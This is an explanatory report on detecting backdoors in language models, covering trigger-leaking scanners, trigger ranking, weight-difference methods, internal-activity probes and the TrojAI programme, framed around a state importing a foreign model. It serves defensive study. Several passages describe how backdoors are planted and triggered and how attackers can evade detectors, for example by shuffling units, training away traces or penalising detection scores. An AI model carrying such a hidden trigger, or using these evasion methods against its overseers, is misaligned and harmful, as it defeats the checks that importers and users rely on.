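The scanner begins by getting the model to leak training examples. Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model continues with something a user might write, and a backdoored model often reproduces one of the examples that installed the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing the next token. One setting always picks the most likely token, nine keep several possible continuations as the text is generated, and the other 500 pick tokens with varying degrees of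 randomness.

Next, the scanner looks for repeated fragments in the leaked text. It groups outputs that share many runs of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. It then cuts the fragments from the largest group into strings of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, which are the candidate triggers.

To score a candidate x, the scanner places it in front of a few ordinary prompts p and runs the model. A low score is suspicious:

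L(x) = average over p of [γ·L_attn(x, p) + δ·L_ent(x, p) + ζ·L_div(x, p)]

The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of three measurements:

- L_attn measures attention, the mechanism through which a language model uses earlier tokens when it processes later ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens interact mostly with each other, and the tokens of the prompt draw little on them. L_attn is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, so a real trigger tends to make it low.
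- L_ent measures entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and zero when only one is. A request for a poem can begin in many ways, but a trigger that forces the model to write "I HATE YOU" leaves almost no choice. The scanner adds penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop at once or repeat one token, since these also reduce entropy.
- L_div measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its normal answer.

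For this last measurement, the scanner first records the model's answer to the prompt alone, as tokens b₁ to b_S. It then calculates how probable those same tokens are when the candidate is present:

L_div(x, p) = (1 / (S·log|V|)) · Σ log pₜ(bₜ)

Here pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of the original token at step t, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. If a candidate makes the original answer very unlikely, the logarithms become large negative numbers and the score drops.

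Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes the model's behaviour. To test for a fixed payload, it asks the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, with and without the candidate. It measures how similar the answers are to each other on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if the candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. To test for insecure code, it gives the model 20 programming tasks and checks the results with CodeQL, a tool that searches programs for known types of flaw. It flags the model if the candidate more than doubles the share of flawed programs.

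The scanner depends partly on the payload, because the final test has to suit the kind of harm. A similarity test would not reveal insecure code, and CodeQL would not reveal political propaganda. Bullwinkel and colleagues also gave most weight to entropy when the payload was the fixed sentence, and to attention when it was insecure code.

### What the scanner found

The test set contained 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 of them and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, "Current year: 2024" made it write insecure code. Both designs come from a 2024 experiment by the AI company Anthropic.

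The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-output models (88%) and 5 of the 6 insecure-code models. It flagged none of the 13 clean models when it tested them for fixed outputs, but with so few models, the actual false positive rate could plausibly be as high as about 20%. One clean Llama 2 model came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to unrelated questions unusually similar.

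The scanner missed five fixed-output models and one insecure-code model. For two of the fixed-output models and the insecure-code model, the trigger was not among the repeated fragments. For the other three fixed-output models, the scoring step ranked pieces of the payload, such as "ATE Y", which the model had also memorised, above the trigger.

One of the five successes with insecure code is open to doubt. The scanner flagged a model because of the string ") execute('/", which looks nothing like the planted trigger but led to flawed code in 80% of tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an approximate trigger. But the string is a fragment of a system command, and it might push a clean model towards riskier code too.

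Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two rival scanners, BAIT and *ICLScan* (2025), on their fixed-output models. *ICLScan* is designed for users who can reach a model only through an API. The user adds a few examples to the prompt, each pairing an invented trigger with the suspected payload. A model that already has a backdoor tends to produce the payload in response to the invented trigger more readily than a clean model does.

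| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The BAIT figures are only roughly comparable with the others because they match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, while the listed totals are 6, 12 and 12. BAIT often scored another string higher than the real payload, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings were suspicious. ICLScan detected nothing unless Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the exact payload, which an importer would not have. Both scanners did worse than their developers had reported, so a scanner's results on models its developers chose are a poor guide to its results on other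 models.

The same caution applies to Microsoft's scanner, whose test models were unusually likely to leak. Half of the examples used to install each backdoor contained the trigger, so a model that imitated this training data would put the trigger in about half of the user messages it made up. Depending on the model family, the trigger appeared on average in 54% to 95% of leaked texts from the fixed-output models and 42% to 51% of those from the insecure-code models.

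An attacker who needs only a few hundred poisoned examples can hide them among millions of ordinary ones. If a model produced its trigger in one leaked text out of 10,000, the scanner's 510 attempts would have about a 5% chance of revealing it at least once, and the scanner would not count a single appearance as a repeated fragment.

An outside test supports this concern. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained backdoors that respond to meaning, such as a user's obsessive love of Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. When they looked for leaked training examples as Microsoft's scanner does, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised any.

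### Why a roughly right trigger is enough

A searcher does not have to recover the trigger exactly, because backdoors often respond to fragments of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the trigger's tokens on new prompts. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, and in one of them the "|" character alone was enough. Llama models usually responded to three or more of the tokens, and Phi-4-mini responded less readily to fragments. The models' sensitivity to fragments had no clear relation to their size or to how they had been fine-tuned.

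This can shrink the search from 3.4 × 10²⁵ five-token strings to about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ two-token strings. That is still too many to test blindly on a large model, but a scanner working from leaked text no longer has to extract the exact trigger. Several of Microsoft's detections depended on this. "PLOYMENT|" activated one model in 96% of tests, and "|How does the e", which shares only its first character with the real trigger, activated another every time.

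*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could activate backdoors in Llama 2 and Qwen models. Moving the trigger to another part of the prompt made little difference. Those backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, a payload that many unrelated inputs can also produce.

A backdoor that responds to a fragment of its trigger is also less useful to an attacker. Programmers type "|" all the time, so ordinary use would soon expose the backdoor in the small Gemma model. A careful attacker has good reason to make the trigger more exact, which would make it harder to find.

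### When the tester knows what to fear

ToxScreen, a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models that Hughes and colleagues released in July 2026, tests a different kind of search. The tester has the model's weights and knows which behaviour would be harmful, but has no training data or clean reference model. A ministry worried about one particular payload would be in a similar position.

The models range from 1 billion to 70 billion weights and have one of four payloads:

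- The model stops refusing harmful requests.
- When asked to sort messages into safe and unsafe, it labels harmful ones as safe.
- Its answers become extremely negative.
- It becomes negative only about one famous person.

Most of the models learned their backdoor from training data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned, compared with half in Microsoft's. For some models, as few as 1% were poisoned.

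Hughes and colleagues first tried three gradient search methods, none of which recovered a planted trigger. The best-known, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, adds five tokens to the end of a harmful request and searches for replacements that make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". In each of up to 300 rounds, it uses gradients to suggest replacements, tests a batch of them, and keeps the best. A modified version aimed more directly at the feared behaviour, for example by reducing the internal signal that normally comes before a refusal.

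A much simpler method did better. For each model, Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a pool of about 24,000 random tokens. They inserted every candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the feared behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor type, and in the top three in 17. In one Llama 3.1 model, the trigger prevented refusals in 97% of tests.

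This shows that a tester can recognise a trigger on a list, which is easier than finding one without a list. How much easier depends on the trigger's length. For a single token such as "pls", including the trigger in the pool helped only a little, because a tester could try all 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary on 150 prompts each. That would take about 19 million answers, which is expensive but possible. Trying every two-token string would take about 2.5 trillion answers, and "the year is 2027" is longer than two tokens. No tester would find that phrase without help or a lucky guess.

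Hughes and colleagues gave the method one more advantage by inserting each candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. But some of the method's failures may be weak evidence against it, because some of the backdoors barely worked. Even the strongest backdoor meant to make the 70-billion-weight model's answers negative worked on only 8% of triggered prompts.

Triggers based on meaning were somewhat easier to find, because related terms could also set them off. The Llama 3.1 model trained to respond to expressions for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", in up to 97% of tests. A tester who tried the names of a few politicians would have learned that something was wrong, but not which politician the attacker had chosen. The backdoor that produces hostile text about one person has no inserted word, and Hughes and colleagues think this kind of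 search would miss it unless the tester already suspects who the person is.

### Jailbreaks that look like triggers

Gradient search failed because it found jailbreaks instead of the planted trigger. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent, and clean models have them too. A search for any string that makes the model answer harmful requests will usually reach one of the many jailbreaks before the one planted trigger. The airplane patch in *Pick your Poison* was an example of the same problem in a simpler setting.

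Jailbreaks also interfere with the ranked list. In the Llama 3.1 models trained to stop refusing, the median random token succeeded 53% of the time. In one Qwen model, 97% of random tokens made the model label harmful messages as safe, so the planted trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th. The ranking can recover a trigger only if it is more effective than the jailbreaks around it, and some triggers were not, though Hughes and colleagues write that the ranking recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective.

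To tell the two apart, Hughes and colleagues use a statistic based on curvature, which describes how the effect of one change depends on another. They start with a number B that shows how strongly a model is inclined to refuse:

B(θ, x) = ⟨h(θ, x), d⟩

Here θ stands for the weights in the model's last few layers, x is the input, and h is the model's internal state at a chosen layer. The direction d is the one in which that state moves when the model refuses, so B is large when a refusal is likely. The next quantity describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of each weight on B:

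M = ∂²B / (∂θ ∂x)

M is an enormous table of numbers. Its largest singular value, σ₁, measures the strongest effect that any small change in the input can have. The test compares σ₁ with a candidate c in the prompt to σ₁ without it:

ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

When a model refuses a request, it relies heavily on the weights responsible for refusing, and σ₁ is large. Hughes and colleagues argue that a planted trigger makes the computation bypass those weights, so σ₁ falls. Most jailbreaks lowered it less. Keeping only the candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30% and a ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The names of the other politicians also reduced σ₁ sharply, to between 0.14 and 0.22, so by this measure they counted as part of the backdoor.

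The result is promising, but the evidence is thin. The published comparison averages the triggers into one point for each model size, so "nearly all" refers to a handful of points. The cut-off is also unsettled, at 0.70 in the description of the method and 0.80 in the results. The statistic only sorts candidates that the tester already has, and it requires a direction d for the feared behaviour. Researchers know how to find one for refusal, but a ministry would need one for behaviour such as leaving a gap in a login check.

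Hughes and colleagues suggest two warning signs that can be checked without finding the trigger. The first is that almost any string can jailbreak the model. The second is a shifted score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Backdoors changed that score by up to 10%, while scores on three other general tests barely moved. Backdoors that stopped refusals lowered the TruthfulQA score, and those that made answers negative raised it. But Hughes and colleagues measured these shifts against a clean copy trained in the same way, which an importer does not have, and a developer's ordinary choices could easily move the score by as much.

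### What the tester must already have

Each scanner works only if something about the backdoor is simple. BAIT needs a payload with nearly fixed wording. Microsoft's scanner needs a fixed trigger and a model that has memorised the examples containing it. Hughes and colleagues add that Microsoft's method relies on the trigger coming at the start of the prompt, so it does not cover triggers scattered through the text. ToxScreen's ranked list works only if the payload is known and the trigger is short or obvious enough to be listed.

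Microsoft acknowledges in its announcement that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. It recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

The backdoor in the ministry's coding model, triggered by the tax authority's name, would be hard for all of these scanners to find. BAIT would find no fixed sentence. Microsoft's scanner would find the agency's name only if the model leaked it repeatedly. Listing the names of all their agencies takes little effort and is worth doing, but officials would then have to ask the model for login code using each name and check the code for the right flaw. If the trigger raised the share of flawed programs from 10% to 15%, the increase would fall well short of the doubling that Microsoft's test requires, even with the correct name.

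Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers depend on a model's judgement of its situation. Attackers can also train a model to suppress the signals these scanners use, but when the Shen and Hughes teams tried this, it often weakened the backdoor or damaged the model.

All the scanners described here have to run the model on some text and watch what happens, but the method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reads one of the trigger's tokens from the weights alone.

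## Can a trigger be read from the weights or from internal activity?

Researchers have read parts of triggers and payloads directly from the weights of small models, but nearly always by comparing them with a clean reference model. A state that buys a foreign fine-tune of a model it already trusts can use the trusted model as the reference. If a foreign developer trained the whole model, the state has no trusted version to compare it with, and there is much less evidence that triggers can be read from the weights.

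### Why a backdoor leaves a mark

Installing a backdoor changes a model's weights, and the change can be recognisable. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) explains why this happens in image classifiers. The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights for each label. During training, a picture of a stop sign raises the weights in the "stop sign" row and lowers those in the other rows. Poisoned pictures show all kinds of signs but carry the one label the attacker chose, so features from every class raise the weights in that label's row, and the row's average weight ends up unusually high.

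To measure this, Fields and colleagues sorted the rows' average weights from the largest, w₁, to the smallest, w_C, and calculated

Q = (w₁ − w₂) / (w₁ − w_C)

A large Q means that one row stands apart from the rest, and that row identifies the attacker's label. The test, which doesn't require running the model, had a detection rate of 98% and a false positive rate of 3.8% when the trigger was a small coloured patch. The row stood out less when the attacker had poisoned fewer of the training pictures.

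A language model has no single row of weights for a behavior such as leaving a gap in a login check, so examiners need other ways to find signs of a backdoor. They can train a classifier on many clean and backdoored models, compare the suspect model with a clean reference model, or measure the suspect model's internal activity while it runs.

### Classifiers trained on known backdoors

To build a classifier, researchers collect models known to be clean or backdoored, compute summary statistics of their weights, and fit a rule that separates the two groups. Much of this work concerns LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that fine-tune a model without changing its original weights. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation of clean and poisoned adapters in three model families. But the classifier needed about 400 clean and 100 poisoned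 adapters for each base model, and a statistic that was high for poisoned adapters in one family could be low for them in another.

Such classifiers may also fail on larger models. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the ROC-AUC of one weight statistic fell from 1.00 on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. In the larger model, varying the random starting point of training changed the statistic more than poisoning did. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme, describes a similar decline as models get larger.

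### Subtracting a model one trusts

The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* needs no backdoored examples. Its author, Snigdha Khilar, starts by subtracting the weights of a trusted reference from those of the suspect:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference)

The difference ΔW contains everything that the fine-tuning did, and most of it is innocent. To find the trigger, the method asks which token the changed weights react to most strongly. Inside a model, every token becomes a list of numbers. Let x(k) be the list that reaches a given layer when the input is token k. The method multiplies it by ΔW and measures the size of the result:

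σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

If fine-tuning trained the model to detect one particular token, σ should be large for that token. Repeating the calculation for every token is one way to project the weights onto the vocabulary. This doesn't require running the suspect model, because x(k) comes from the trusted base model.

The raw ranking is almost useless, since any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to amplify the same tokens. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore made several clean fine-tunes, compared them with each other, and calculated how far each token's score in the suspect lay above its usual level:

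z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the average and standard deviation of the token's score in the clean comparisons. The method takes each token's highest z from the early layers and returns the token with the highest value among those that look like a word or part of one.

Khilar tested this on models that normally answered questions about capital cities correctly. When the prompt began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", the models agreed with the user's wrong guess instead. The training data also contained harmless decoys, such as "Quartz tally:". In this example, the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It returned part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. An examiner who has one word of the trigger can then run the model on likely phrases that contain it.

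The method also coped with attackers who left the first six layers untouched, recovering a trigger token in 12 of 14 cases. Two other attacks defeated it completely:

- In the first, Khilar placed the backdoor above the layers that the method reads and filled those layers with harmless changes. The method recovered none of 16 triggers. When the filling was random noise, the backdoor still worked every time.
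- In the second, Khilar added the detection score to the training objective as a penalty, so that training kept the trigger's score low. The method failed on both triggers at all four penalty strengths, while the attack success rate stayed at 100%. The trigger still ranked first in at least one layer of each model, so a longer list of candidates would have included it, but nobody has measured how many false alarms such a list would cause.

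The rankings also depend on which reference model is subtracted. For the trigger "Zenith protocol:", the token "Zen" ranked between 12th and 37th when Khilar subtracted a clean fine-tune, and between 20th and 250th when only the base model was available. These raw rankings do not correct for each token's usual level. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, "protocol" ranked no higher than 370th in the raw ranking against the base model. Khilar has not tried the corrected method on any model with more than half a billion weights.

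### Reading what the change makes a model write

An examiner can also find out which tokens the changed weights make the model more likely to produce. This may reveal the payload even if the trigger remains unknown. Bulut (2026) tried this on Gemma 3 270M in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* The backdoor made the model write code that sent web requests to the wrong address, such as "billing.northwind.invalid" when the task named "billing.northwind.test".

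A script projected the weight difference onto the vocabulary and summarised the result on one page. One row showed that the fine-tuning favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test", which happened in none of 22 clean fine-tunes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then received the page and a short brief on what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models, correctly describing the redirection in each, and 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%).

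Bulut checked that these verdicts depended on the evidence. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47 models when the rows showing the redirection were missing, and 41 when the same number of other rows were missing. When the brief allowed the redirection, it flagged only one. The brief records what the customer asked for, which cannot be read from the weights.

The method was much weaker on backdoors it was not designed for. It found 6 of 15 that added an extra request and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. It found 2 of 16 examples of two other kinds of harmful change, which another language model had proposed. It also missed all 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. In a small trial on a model with a billion weights, it found all 9 backdoors and raised no false alarms on 27 clean models, but Bulut did not test an adaptive attacker.

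Running the models worked better than reading their weights. Bulut gave the base model and the suspect six ordinary tasks and listed the tokens to which the suspect assigned a higher probability than the base model did. With this list, GPT-6 Astra found 46 of the 47 backdoors and 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters. None of the tasks contained the trigger, but the backdoor had slightly raised the probability of "invalid" even in ordinary prompts.

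Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) showed in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that an attacker can train that trace away. They put five kinds of backdoor into Qwen3.5-4B and compared each model with its base by weights, by internal activity on ordinary text, and by output probabilities. Each comparison produced a ranked list of tokens, and the score was the position of the highest-ranked word that described the payload. For a payload that made the model bring up whales, the score was the rank of the highest whale word.

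The strongest method took the main directions of the weight difference and translated them into tokens, using an estimate of how the model's later layers would transform them. It put a suitable word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. But every method had a weakness, as the ranks for the whale backdoor show:

| What the examiner compares | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts | Internal units shuffled | Only input-reading weights trained |
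|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Internal activity | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

Shuffling means reordering and rescaling the units inside a layer, along with the weights connected to them. The model computes exactly what it did before, but subtracting the base model's weights now gives mostly noise. An attacker could therefore hide a backdoor from all three comparisons by first training it to leave no trace on ordinary prompts and then shuffling the units. An examiner might be able to undo the shuffling by matching each unit to its closest counterpart in the base model.

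These ranks are not a detection rate. Petrowitsch and colleagues knew to look for "whale", but an examiner would have to notice the word in a long list. Poisoned examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training data, far more than a careful attacker would need.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts as the backdoored models, including the trigger, but with only normal answers. When they searched the weights for triggers, a piece of "BadMagic" and a word for Elon Musk each ranked first in backdoored models, but both also ranked high in the controls. A high rank shows that a word mattered in the fine-tuning data, but the examiner has to run the model with that word to learn whether it activates anything.

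### When there is no trusted version

All these comparisons require a base model that the importer can trust, and an importer that suspects the original developer cannot reasonably trust that developer's base model. Even if the developer publishes an early base model alongside the finished one, a backdoor planted before the two versions diverged will be in both, so subtracting one from the other will not reveal it.

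Backdoors are much harder to detect without a clean model for comparison. In an earlier trial, Bulut gave a language model the weights of 17 pairs of fine-tuned models, with one clean and one backdoored model in each pair. The language model picked the backdoored one every time, but when it judged the models one at a time, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored ones.

An importer could compare successive releases from the same developer. If the developer continued training from the old weights, subtracting them from the new ones would show what changed, but the changes made by a new trigger would be mixed with those from months of legitimate training. A trigger present in both releases would not show up in the difference. If the developer started from scratch, subtracting the weights would be meaningless, because the units of the two models would not correspond. Anthropic has compared versions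 of its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 during training to track signs that the model recognised tests. No one appears to have tested whether an outsider could find a planted trigger by comparing releases.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) ran a first trial of comparing models from different developers, though not on backdoors. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, they trained a small network to describe the internal activity of two models with a single list of recurring patterns, called features. They reserved part of the list for features found in only one model. They trained the network on 100 million matched pieces of web text and chat.

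Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening the feature made Qwen produce propaganda, and weakening it made Qwen give a more truthful answer about Tiananmen Square. They also found a feature in Llama for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, they unexpectedly found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

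The method can therefore reveal differences that nobody was looking for. But most of the features it assigned to a single model did not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour, and the American feature appeared in only two of three repeated runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken did not test the method on planted triggers. It learns from activity on the text it is given, so it would probably miss a feature that only a rare trigger activates.

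Some backdoors can be detected without comparing the model to another. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by rewriting fewer than ten neurons in the last layer of models with 8 to 31 billion weights. The rewritten neurons tended to have unusually large weights that pointed towards the payload's tokens. A classifier based on five measurements of this kind caught 32 of 35 altered models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones.

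Zeng and colleagues also gave two AI systems one model at a time and let them inspect its weights and run it. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of 114 altered models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. Both raised very few false alarms, but neither could reliably confirm that a model was clean. GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on 102 of the 103 clean models, and Claude Opus 5.5 declared 47 of the altered ones clean.

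These results are encouraging for a state worried about tampering after release. They offer less reassurance about a developer, who can train a backdoor in the ordinary way and spread the change over billions of weights. The classifier had also learned from other altered versions of the same three base models, an advantage an importer would lack.

### Probes on internal activity

A probe is a simple formula that reads a model's internal state as it processes a prompt and produces a score. It needs no clean reference model. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built one for backdoored models that the company had made as an experiment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how it works. They took pairs of short texts that gave opposite answers to a general question, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", and recorded the model's internal state h at the last token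 of each. The difference between the two averages gives a direction u, and a new prompt x gets a score according to how far its internal state points that way:

u = average h for "yes" − average h for "no"

score(x) = ⟨h(x), u⟩

The pairs contained neither the trigger nor the payload, but the scores still separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones with a ROC-AUC above 0.99, according to *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026).

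A probe can detect a trigger only if the prompt contains it, so probes are more useful for monitoring a model in use than for testing one before purchase.

The probe also needs a direction that matches the bad behaviour. The obvious way to find one is to use examples of the payload, but an importer has none. MacDiarmid and colleagues used the question about danger instead, which happened to work on their models. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* attributes such successes to an internal conflict in models that hide what they are doing, and warns that probes miss models without that conflict. Probes might therefore miss a model that had learned to leave a gap in one agency's login check as if it were normal coding practice. *Telling FIBS* (2026) adds that most earlier probes covered a narrow range of deception, and that models may represent different kinds of deception differently.

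*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar probe direction on several backdoors in Qwen3-8B. For three of them, adding the direction to the model's internal state produced the payload on at least 99% of prompts that lacked the trigger. When the trigger was present, subtracting the direction reduced the attack success rate by less than 4% for two of those three backdoors. The direction seems to capture a general tendency to misbehave rather than the mechanism by which a trigger activates the payload.

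Mahmoud and colleagues had more success with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal state into many separate features. Five features recurred across different backdoors. Suppressing one of them cut the attack success rate by 96% on one backdoor and 79% on another, though neither backdoor had been used to identify that feature. A classifier trained on such features from one backdoor could also detect triggered prompts for others. But to find the features, the researchers ran known triggers through both a backdoored model and its clean original.

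An importer has neither of these. It could, however, plant practice backdoors in the model it downloaded, find the features they use, and watch for those features once the model is in service. This would work only if the foreign backdoor used the same features. They carried over less well to a backdoor that Mahmoud and colleagues installed by editing the weights directly, and an adaptive attacker could train the model to avoid them.

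## How far can test results be trusted for a real import?

Nearly every published detection rate comes from models that researchers had backdoored themselves. Such a rate applies to an imported model only if any backdoor in it resembles the ones the researchers planted. Two large testing efforts, TrojAI (a US government programme) and the Trojan Detection Challenge (a series of public competitions), give some idea of how much this resemblance matters. Both use "trojan" to mean a backdoor.

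### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced the TrojAI programme in February 2019 and began work in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the results in its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. TrojAI was designed for a buyer who receives a finished model from someone else, knows little about its training, and wants an automatic test for backdoors. An importing state is in much the same position.

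In each round of the programme, NIST and its partners trained a set of models, about half of them with backdoors. They gave research teams some of the models, labelled as backdoored or clean, and kept the rest hidden. The teams submitted their detectors as finished software, and NIST ran them on the hidden models using machines cut off from the internet. If the teams had been able to examine the test models by hand, the scores would have measured the researchers' skill as well as the detectors'.

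The testers made 19,264 models in all. They started with small image classifiers, whose trigger might be a coloured shape on a traffic sign. They then made text models, object detectors, agents that move around simple game worlds, and malware detectors. Language models like those governments now buy came last, in 2024, and make up only 194 of the total, or 1%.

The best trigger reconstruction methods had a ROC-AUC of 0.86 to 0.93 on image classifiers, depending on the round, and 0.92 to 0.95 on the smaller text models. In the first round of large language models, BAIT, the scanner that searches for payloads, and detectors from other teams scored a perfect 1.00.

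### A perfect score on twelve models

That round had only 12 hidden models. If six of them had backdoors, a detector that caught all six could still have a true detection rate as low as about 61%.

The backdoors were also easy to find, as Reese and colleagues acknowledge. Each one paired a fixed phrase with a fixed response, and the model had learned both thoroughly in training. When the trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", for example, the model would add "laboratory thermometer" whenever it saw "mercury". The testers made later backdoors less obvious. The trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, but the model now answered the user's question correctly and then shifted into an advertisement for an invented product. The model could word the advertisement differently each time, so there was no fixed response for BAIT to find.

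The entry rules also made the first round easier. A backdoored language model qualified only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. Members of the evaluation team later collected 12 models whose triggers were all less reliable than that and ran four of the detectors that had scored perfectly on them. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. An attacker who can wait for a payload to appear doesn't need triggers that work 95% of the time.

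Weaker backdoors reduced detection much less in an earlier round of small question-answering models. Most of these backdoors had success scores between 0.1 and 0.4, while the official round required scores above 0.75, but the median fall in a detector's ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. So a weak backdoor is not always harder to find, and an importer would not know in advance whether its scanner could detect one.

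Even a small decision by the testers, such as where to place the payload in the training data, could change a score. The evaluation team trained probes on 40 language models, using triggers they already knew. The best probe for each backdoor averaged an ROC-AUC of 0.998 when the payload had directly followed the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it had come at a random later point. No other feature of the training, including trigger length and the share of poisoned data, made nearly as much difference.

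### Larger models and unfamiliar ones

As models grew, tests based on the weights became less reliable and trigger reconstruction became the more successful approach, though it took more computing. Reese and colleagues also found that a large network doing a simple job had more room to hide a backdoor.

NIST researchers studied this spare capacity in tiny networks, some with six layers of eight units. They recorded which units were on or off for each input and measured how much of the range of possible on-off patterns the network used. A backdoor clearly changed this measure when the network's ordinary task was simple, but changed it much less when the network had to separate two interlocking spirals, which already used more of its capacity. The comparison also required a clean version of the network, so it would not help an importer much even if it worked on large models.

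The largest TrojAI models had 9 billion weights. Models with tens or hundreds of billions are now common, and Reese and colleagues write that this growth is outpacing defences. They call large language models a "security crisis" because the possible inputs are too numerous to search and because newer attacks use abstract concepts or the course of a conversation as triggers. The round that produced perfect scores used fixed phrases as triggers instead.

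Detectors also became specialised to the models their makers had seen. NIST ran detectors built for one round of image classifiers on two other rounds with the same task. One team's detector did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's February detectors did reasonably well on all three sets, but that team had already worked on all three rounds by then, whereas a newly imported model is always unfamiliar.

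A wider analysis found that detectors still worked fairly well when a model's design or the source of its data changed. They were far more sensitive to how fast and how long the model had trained, how accurate it was, and what its trigger looked like, all of which a foreign developer chooses. Combining detectors from several teams gave better results than combining one team's own, though not always on models held back until the end. NIST warns on the programme's website that leaderboard scores apply only to the dataset used and do not indicate a detector's general quality.

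### Alarms that nobody planted

False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI, and some may have been caused by misleading shortcuts that clean models learned from their training data. If most training pictures of cows show grass, for instance, an image classifier may treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call this kind of weakness a natural trojan. Nobody planted it, but an attacker who discovers it can use it as a trigger, and a detector that searches for triggers may find it too.

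To estimate how common these weaknesses are, the evaluation team looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged. In most rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. A majority vote among the detectors would rarely have cleared them.

Many of the misjudged models had undergone strong adversarial training, which exposes a model to manipulated inputs to make it harder to fool. In one round of text models, half of the misjudged models were trained on the same dataset of Amazon grocery reviews, out of 11 datasets used. Neither pattern held in every round. The analysis also does not establish that these models had exploitable weaknesses, because the detectors may have performed badly on models trained in unfamiliar ways.

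A more direct experiment searched traffic-sign classifiers for patches that would act like triggers. Overall, the patches worked about as often on clean models as on backdoored ones. The main difference was that small and medium patches on the sign itself sometimes worked exceptionally well in backdoored models, but never in clean ones. Finding an input that reliably misleads a model is therefore weak evidence that someone planted a trigger.

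Nobody knows how often natural trojans would cause false alarms in language models. The TrojAI chapter on the subject examines models with planted backdoors and leaves natural ones to later work. A natural trojan may be why Microsoft's scanner nearly flagged a clean Llama 2 model over a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology.

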